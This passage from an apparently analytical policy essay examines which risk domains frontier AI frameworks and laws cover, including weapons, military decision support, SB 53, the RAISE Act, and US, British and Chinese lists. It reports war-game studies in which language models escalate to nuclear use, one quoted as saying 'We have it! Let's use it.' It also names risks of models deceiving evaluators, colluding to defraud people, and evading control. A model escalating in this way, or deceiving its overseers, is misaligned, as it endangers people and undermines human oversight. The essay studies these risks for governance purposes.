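Explosives are probably the easiest omission to defend. People have built large bombs for decades without AI, and the hard parts are getting the materials and avoiding the police. The harm can still be severe by some definitions. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, far below the thousands of deaths that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses as its bar. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower bar, which includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in one incident. Neither framework has a category for explosives.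 A developer could sensibly check that its model refuses to help with bombs, even if it sets no capability threshold for them.

Most conventional arms depend on factories, which a model can't replace. Drones are a partial exception, because the parts are cheap and software can do much of the work of a trained pilot. A model that wrote reliable software for coordinating fifty drones could remove an obstacle for a small group. The drone attacks that worried Brundage and colleagues in 2018 are therefore more plausible now that models write good code. Evaluators could test for this ability in a flight simulator, without building any drones.

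### Why OpenAI studies nuclear weapons without tracking them

OpenAI gave two main reasons for moving nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories in April 2025. Basic facts about weapon design are public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified, so a company can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. A builder would also need specialised equipment and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion.

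The scarcity of fissile material is a good reason to think a terrorist group with a chatbot is unlikely to build a nuclear bomb. The classification of nuclear weapons information is a much weaker reason, because it means only that OpenAI can't measure the risk.

Neither reason is very reassuring when a government wants its first nuclear bomb. The government may already have uranium and money but lack engineers who can get an enrichment plant to work, and a model might help with that. OpenAI's definition of the risk seems to cover this case, since it includes significantly speeding up the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected".

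The argument about fissile material doesn't apply to radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and could use sources from hospitals and factories. OpenAI prioritizes nuclear research because it expects nuclear weapons to do far more damage. That is reasonable, although a radiological attack could make part of a city unusable and cost billions of dollars.

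In its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI repeated its reasoning about nuclear weapons. The framework includes them under CBRN, as the EU code requires, but its upper two CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. A model could therefore become very good at nuclear engineering without reaching either tier.

### Anthropic's work with the US nuclear weapons agency

Anthropic dealt with the secrecy by starting a partnership in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the partners were looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. The agency also assesses whether Anthropic's models could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Its specialists can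 compare a model's answers with classified knowledge that Anthropic's own staff may not see.

The partners then built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they based it on the agency's list of nuclear risk indicators and checked it on more than 300 invented prompts, to protect users' privacy. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests, and Anthropic has since used it on real conversations, as the company reports in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership*.

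That accuracy is less impressive if dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose a million conversations about nuclear subjects include 100 worrying ones, and the classifier correctly classifies 96% of each kind. It would catch 96 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 40,000 others. It could still be useful as a first filter, as long as someone checked the flagged conversations before suspending any users.

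The classifier detects what users are asking about but doesn't measure how much the model could help them. Only the agency's assessments address that, and outsiders can't check them against classified information. The arrangement also depends on a government willing to help. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could copy it, but a Chinese developer is unlikely to get the same help from the US government.

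Anthropic's safety policy no longer commits it to assessing nuclear and radiological risks, even though the partnership gives it a better way to assess them than most developers have.

### What models do in simulated crises

A model could also make nuclear war more likely by giving bad advice to a government that already has nuclear weapons. Researchers study this by putting models in charge of countries in simulated crises.

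*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind. Eight copies of one model each led a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers scored each action for escalation, from −2 for calming a conflict to 60 for a nuclear attack.

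All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, even when the simulation began without conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without safety training. That version once justified an attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues described their study as a proof of concept, and these models are now very old. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results for 12 newer models.

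Users may be able to reduce escalation quite easily. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

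The experiment shows that a careful user can make a model more restrained, but not that users in a real crisis will do so. An officer who believes an attack is coming may write a very different prompt. The countries also still escalated over the two weeks, though by less.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crisis games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one, which let them bluff. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (the smaller kind meant for the battlefield) in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

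GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when it had a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. The design may partly explain this, because each game had a winner and the models had no voters or families to consider.

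### Why the results vary so much

The wording of a test can affect the result as much as the model does. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country whose enemy had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt called for victory and did not mention civilians. Five models chose a nuclear strike in nearly every version of the test. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a strike in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. An instruction to reason only in English raised the English rate from 40% to 93%, though it added no information about the crisis.

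The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses more realistic choices. It has 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, with real countries as the decision-makers. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. They chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and it was almost always a threat. Nuclear attacks made up less than 2% of each model's answers.

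All three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Advise a country that is expected to win and can't suffer retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |
| Payne | Lead a country against a nuclear-armed rival over many turns | 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options for a real country | Under 2% of answers |

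The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a game with many turns gives a model many chances to use a weapon. But they differ far too much for anyone to call GPT-5.2 restrained or quick to use weapons without describing the situation. A company could easily design a test that made its model look safe.

Models can give different advice when asked the same question. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect bias or real differences in how the countries plan to use their weapons. Consistency isn't enough for safety, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear attacks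 most often.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. They cite an earlier war game between the US and China, without nuclear options, which showed that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Without more such comparisons, it is hard to say how much worse a model's advice would be than a human expert's.

Legal questions may be easier to grade than strategic ones, because experts can disagree about whether a threat is wise but will mostly agree that bombing a working hospital full of patients is illegal. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the design by Rivera and colleagues to measure legal risk and moral harm in military decisions.

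### Who tests the systems that armed forces use

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to everyone still has to assess the model's systemic risks, but the Act does not cover a targeting system that an army builds on that model. Company frameworks leave a similar gap. For example, OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons is about terrorism by non-state actors.

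Armed forces run their own tests but rarely publish the results. Rivera and colleagues cite a July 2023 press report that the US defence department was testing five language models as military planners in a simulated conflict. An officer involved said the military could deploy one "in the very near term".

At the time of that study, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had policies against military uses of their models, which gave them a reason not to assess those uses. That reason no longer applies once a company sells to a defence ministry, as Anthropic later did.

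Neither the developer nor the military can easily do the assessment alone. The developer knows how it trained the model and can study versions that nobody else has, but it may not see the classified documents, instructions and tools that the military adds. The military knows what it has added but may not know how the model was trained, and it can't study the developer's other versions. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system, because a model may behave differently after someone configures it for a particular job. The partnership between Anthropic and the nuclear agency shows that a company and a government can share this kind of work, but it aims to stop other people from getting weapons. A defence ministry may be less eager to let a supplier examine the ministry's own plans.

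### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most public argument about military uses has been over contracts rather than tests. Anthropic's terms prohibited the US defence department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

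Hegseth had issued the designations under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

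On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its September ruling, which stands unless the court changes it. In late November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Part of the dispute is about how well the technology works. Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons. The appeals court took seriously Hegseth's worry that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down during an operation. Evaluators could inform both claims by measuring how often a system mistakes a civilian for a soldier in poor video, and how often it refuses a lawful order it has misunderstood.

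Surveillance is different because Anthropic objects to it as a violation of rights. A more reliable model would be better at watching people, so a good test result would not address that objection.

The dispute also affects whether developers have reason to run such tests, because a contract that allows any lawful use leaves most decisions to the customer. A developer that reports its model is unfit for a weapon may also anger a powerful customer. Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If so, testers who don't depend on defence contracts would be more likely to publish unfavourable results.

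### Whether there are good reasons to leave military uses out

States have a right to defend themselves, and much military work is lawful. A developer can't decide which side of a war deserves help with its supply lines, and a classifier can't distinguish a just war from an unjust one. These are strong reasons not to set thresholds for conventional arms. They are much weaker reasons not to assess the advice that models give governments in a crisis, because hardly any government wants to start a nuclear war by accident, so the assessment would also benefit the governments that use the advice.

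The argument that arms control already deals with the most dangerous weapons is stronger for building nuclear weapons than for deciding whether to use them. International inspectors track fissile material, and they would probably do more to stop a secret bomb programme than any test of a chatbot. But they don't inspect the software that helps a president choose between a threat and an attack. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a human can keep that promise and still choose from a list of options that a model wrote.

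Arms control may come to depend on assessing AI models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* imagines two countries that sign a treaty and then let their own models help make military decisions. It argues that nobody could realistically enforce such a treaty today, because no method can verify that an advanced model won't escalate catastrophically.

Militaries have good reason not to publish all their test results. A report on how to confuse an army's targeting system would be very useful to its enemies. But the army could give the full results to testers with security clearances and to a few legislators, and announce publicly that the test took place.

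Finally, many weapons depend more on production than on knowledge. This is the best argument for leaving artillery and tanks out of assessments, and a fairly good one for leaving out nuclear terrorism. It fails for military decision support, where the product is advice, and it is getting weaker for drones.

### Weapons that do not exist yet

A list of known threats can't include weapons that nobody has thought of. OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for new biological and chemical threats. Anthropic's threshold for faster research also covers weapons in principle, but the company tests only AI research.

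Tests of general scientific and engineering ability could fill some of the gap. Inventing a weapon usually takes original research, so a model that can't do any is unlikely to invent one. A low score would therefore be reassuring, but the best models no longer get low scores on many scientific tests. A high score is much harder to use, because the same abilities help people design vaccines and batteries. It also doesn't help developers choose a safeguard, because they can't train a classifier to block a weapon that no one can describe.

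The history of nuclear weapons shows both the value and the limits of early warning. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible because they understood that particular discovery. A general test of physicists' ability in 1938 would have given no hint of that possibility.

General tests would therefore work better for deciding when to search for dangerous capabilities than for deciding when safeguards are needed. If a new model did much better than the last one at original research, its developer could give weapons scientists a few weeks to look for dangerous things it could help someone build. The scientists should concentrate on weapons that a small group could make cheaply, because a weapon that needs huge factories would take years to build and be easier for intelligence agencies to spot.

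Governments could also check whether a model is capable of this kind of invention. Some old weapons projects are still classified, so their central ideas should not be in a model's training data. Evaluators with security clearances could give the model the public science of the time and see whether it arrives at the same ideas.

Both exercises are risky because a successful search produces the design for a new weapon. Evaluators would need to work in a secure facility, stop once they had established that an idea was plausible, and keep the details secret. A developer shouldn't run such a search on its own, and not searching at all would be better than searching on an ordinary company network.

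## How laws and public bodies fix the list

Developers used to choose their risk domains more or less freely. State laws in California and New York now determine part of that choice, mostly through how they define "catastrophic risk". A large developer must explain publicly how it assesses catastrophic risks, but it can ignore a harm outside the definition without breaking either law.

### What California's definition covers

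California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these companies must publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

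A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
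- evades the control of its developer or user.

A harm therefore counts only if it is large enough and happens in one of these ways. The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

SB 53 defines cyberattacks more narrowly than most companies do because of its condition about human oversight. Suppose a gang used a model to break into a hospital network and approved each step itself. The law's definition seems not to cover this, regardless of how many patients died. The law is broader on CBRN weapons, because expert-level help counts even when a person is in charge.

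The law's list does not include automated AI research, although half of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared cover it. Such research would count only if it led to one of the listed kinds of incident.

The definition determines what a company has to assess, but not how well. Analyzing an earlier draft, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. The final law also lets companies set their own thresholds, so a company can comply with one that few experts would consider strict enough.

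The same definition limits which employee warnings the law protects. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. An employee who reported that a model discriminated against patients would have to rely on California's older whistleblower rules.

### What "a single incident" leaves out

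SB 53 doesn't define "incident". Its wording excludes harms that add up from many separate events, but presumably not slow harms from a single incident, such as the release of a virus that causes deaths over a year.

If a model's bad medical advice contributed to 10,000 deaths in a year, one patient at a time, the total would be 200 times the law's threshold of 50 deaths. The harm would still fall outside the law's definition, because no single incident would come close to that threshold. Discrimination, loss of privacy, job losses and the gradual decline of public debate fall outside for the same reason, as does most of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk.

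Fraud is harder to classify. An AI agent might steal $600 from each of two million people, $1.2 billion in total. If it did this in one night by breaking into a payment company, that would clearly be one incident. If it spent a year deceiving the victims one by one, its developer could argue that there were two million incidents. An earlier draft of SB 53 would probably have covered both cases, because it referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Legislators later lowered that threshold but narrowed the definition's coverage of repeated harm.

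Other harms happen in a single incident but not in one of the ways the law lists. If a general's autonomous weapons killed 200 protesters during a coup, the weapons would be acting under human direction. If someone built a truck bomb with a model's advice, no CBRN weapon would be involved. If trading agents set off a stock market crash, the lost share value would not count as property damage, because SB 53 expressly excludes it. A model that secretly works for someone other than its user might qualify, since it is arguably evading its user's control.

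Deleting "single incident" would therefore widen the law less than it seems to. To cover manipulation or most seizures of power, legislators would also have to add to the law's list of things the model does.

### New York's matching definition

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm from CBRN weapons and autonomous conduct. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments added the reference to a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law and signed them in March 2026.

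New York's amended act, in the State Senate's text, now defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's law. The laws differ mainly in how officials supervise companies. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

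*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, says the law has inspired a similar framework in Illinois. A shared definition spares companies from preparing two sets of assessments, but any mistake in California's wording is now a mistake in both states, and possibly soon in others.

These states may still think other harms matter. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. The gap is mostly in harms that neither those laws nor the safety laws cover, such as help with a coup.

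### Government testers in the United States and Britain

Government testing bodies have more flexible lists. In June 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick renamed his department's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign AI systems, which is not a standard domain in company frameworks.

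Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its early priorities were dual-use capabilities (such as help with weapons or hacking), societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a team to study criminal uses such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In practice the list changed less than the new name suggests, since the institute still works on societal impacts and its researchers helped run some of the largest experiments on political persuasion.

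Neither government needed a new law to make these changes. A minister could add power concentration to the British list this month, and a successor could remove it just as quickly.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models in mid-2026. The White House did not publish its August 2026 evaluation framework, so outsiders can't tell which domains it covers. There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, particularly those about weapons, but much weaker ones to conceal the names of the domains, which people outside government need in order to point out what is missing.

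### What Congress might add

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would set up evaluations for advanced models and could block dangerous ones. Congress would therefore probably leave much of the choice of domains to officials.

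The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. The draft defined "catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft also covered economic disruption by requiring companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI. In July the sponsors introduced only the draft's "frontier-oversight core" as a bill, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, so the layoff provision seems to have been dropped. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models.

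Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** also relies on independent organisations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Its effect on the list would depend largely on which dangers the regulator considered grounds for refusing approval.

**The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. California and New York left this domain out of their laws. Under the draft, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow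 it to ban fully automated AI research.

Even groups that mainly work on other harms have made catastrophic risk their priority in Congress. In September, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and others signed a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asking the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards. The letter describes catastrophic risks at length and mentions child safety rules for chatbots only as one of several further measures that deserve attention. This emphasis may be tactical, since a broad coalition has to agree on a short list of demands.

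### What Chinese institutions put on their lists

China's main public list is much longer. In September 2026 TC260, a national standards committee, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which is guidance, not law. It sorts risks into three classes: risks inherent in the technology, risks from its applications, and the wider effects of its use on society.

The inherent risks include hallucination, discrimination, leaks of personal data, and models that deceive their evaluators or ignore instructions. They also include the risk, which few Western lists would mention, that other countries might use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. The application risks include robots that injure people, and AI agents that attack computer systems on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate goal. The wider effects range from damage to the environment to loss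 of human control.

TC260 grades risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, so a moderately capable model on a billion phones could rank high. Under the EU's code of practice, wide reach alone isn't enough.

The committee has published a new version every year since 2024. The latest mentions an incident that matches the Hugging Face break-in of two months earlier, though it does not name the developer.

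A long list gives a developer little help in setting priorities, though. If it places hallucination beside loss of control, the developer would have to rely mostly on the grades to decide where to spend its last week before a release.

Chinese researchers who test frontier models use a list closer to the Western one. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers in seven areas:

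- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research and development
- self-replication
- collusion between AI agents.

The lab uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable levels of risk. In July 2025 no model had crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, a domain that OpenAI had dropped three months earlier. The lab also tests for collusion by having several agents work together to defraud people on a social platform. It did not place collusion in a zone, because the risk depends on more than the capability of one model. Most Western companies have left such risks off their lists.

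The lab cites OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and METR when it explains what frontier risks are, so the overlap is not independent evidence that these are the right domains. The additions are more informative because they show that a lab can test for manipulation and collusion without an agreed legal definition of either.

Another way to handle a long list is to match the response to the kind of harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and European universities, recommends tests and capability thresholds before release for harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, and sustained monitoring for effects that build up slowly, such as those on employment and education. It leaves out military uses, as most lists do, although it calls them an important part of AI safety governance.

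### How each list can grow

| Place | Main list | What it names | How someone could add a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Code of practice | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, with a duty to consider others | A signatory identifies another risk, or the Commission revises the code |
| California | SB 53 | CBRN help, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, and evading control, in a single incident | The legislature amends the law |
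| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | The legislature amends the law |
| US government | CAISI's instructions | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and foreign systems | The commerce secretary changes the instructions |
| US Congress | Three proposals, none of them law | Dangerous frontier models, and recursive self-improvement in the SAFE AI Act | Mostly the new regulator |
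| Britain | AI Security Institute's research areas | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, societal impacts and crime | Ministers or the institute change its priorities |
| China | Framework 3.0 | Inherent, application and wider social risks | The standards committee publishes a new version |

To keep California's law up to date with technology, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers. The law does not require the department to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", which determines which harms it covers.

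New York's new office, inside the Department of Financial Services, has somewhat more discretion. It can recommend amendments in a yearly report from 2028. It can also consider requiring developers to report or publish more information if this would help safety and transparency. Such requirements probably couldn't change the statutory definition, but they might be able to make developers publish a list of the domains they have not assessed, which would be a useful first step.

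Incident reports could also reveal a domain missing from the list. Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for future policy, and California will publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. However, most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. A developer wouldn't have to report that its model had persuaded thousands of people to believe a lie. The reports may therefore never show legislators that manipulation is a serious problem, because the law collects evidence mainly about harms it already covers.

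### How companies and laws influence each other

Company practice influenced the form of these laws. California's legislature found that major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", and SB 53 requires each framework to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a wider consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks.

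It is harder to show that companies supplied the domains. SB 53's list closely resembles the most common domains in company frameworks, but it also resembles the examples in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The evidence is clearer for the EU code, whose drafters acknowledged following company practice.

At least one AI company has also tried to influence the law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

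Laws have begun to change company documents in turn. The lower severity threshold in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, more than 50 deaths in one incident, matches the one in California's SB 53 and seems to have been taken from it. The EU code probably explains why the framework covers harmful manipulation.

Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. It covers cyber offence as well as CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Two months later, Anthropic removed cyber operations from its main safety policy. The law may therefore be the reason the compliance framework still covers cyber offence.

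This separation has a drawback. California and New York can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, so each promise it adds is another it could be fined for breaking. A company that wants to study manipulation therefore has a reason to describe the work elsewhere, where it is easier to abandon. The effect is probably modest, because a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that would have to pay it. Bad publicity from a lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent.

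### Whether a fixed list is worth its slowness

A fixed list makes companies easier to compare. When every large developer must publish information on the same harms, readers can see which companies ran tests, which used outside evaluators and which gave only brief, vague answers. The comparison is still limited, because each company chooses its own thresholds.

Enforcement is the stronger reason for a law to define the risks it covers. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a court can apply that rule only if it knows what "catastrophic risk" means. Hochul's objection to the first RAISE Act was reasonable in this respect, because an attorney general could hardly enforce a duty to prevent "serious harm to society".

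The main drawback of fixing the list in law is delay. New York's law will take effect about 19 months after the legislature first passed it. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after it became law. At METR's seven-month doubling rate, the tasks that AI agents can complete would become about six times as long in 18 months. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act, said, "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work" (quoted by Capitol Releases). He would rather have competing independent verifiers who are accountable for results, but they would still need a list of the harms they are accountable for.

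The delay matters less for some domains than others. Biological weapons will probably belong on any list for years. A definition that covers cyberattacks only when nobody supervises the model could look outdated much sooner, particularly if criminals have a person approve each step.

Legislators could keep the fixed definition and make it easier to revise. In California, a short amendment could add "catastrophic risk" to the definitions that the Department of Technology reviews each year. Lawmakers could also let a regulator add a domain by rule, after publishing a threat model and inviting objections. A regulator with that power could also remove a domain under political pressure, so removals should be harder than additions. SB 53 already requires companies to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks, and governments could do at least the same when they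 change their own lists.
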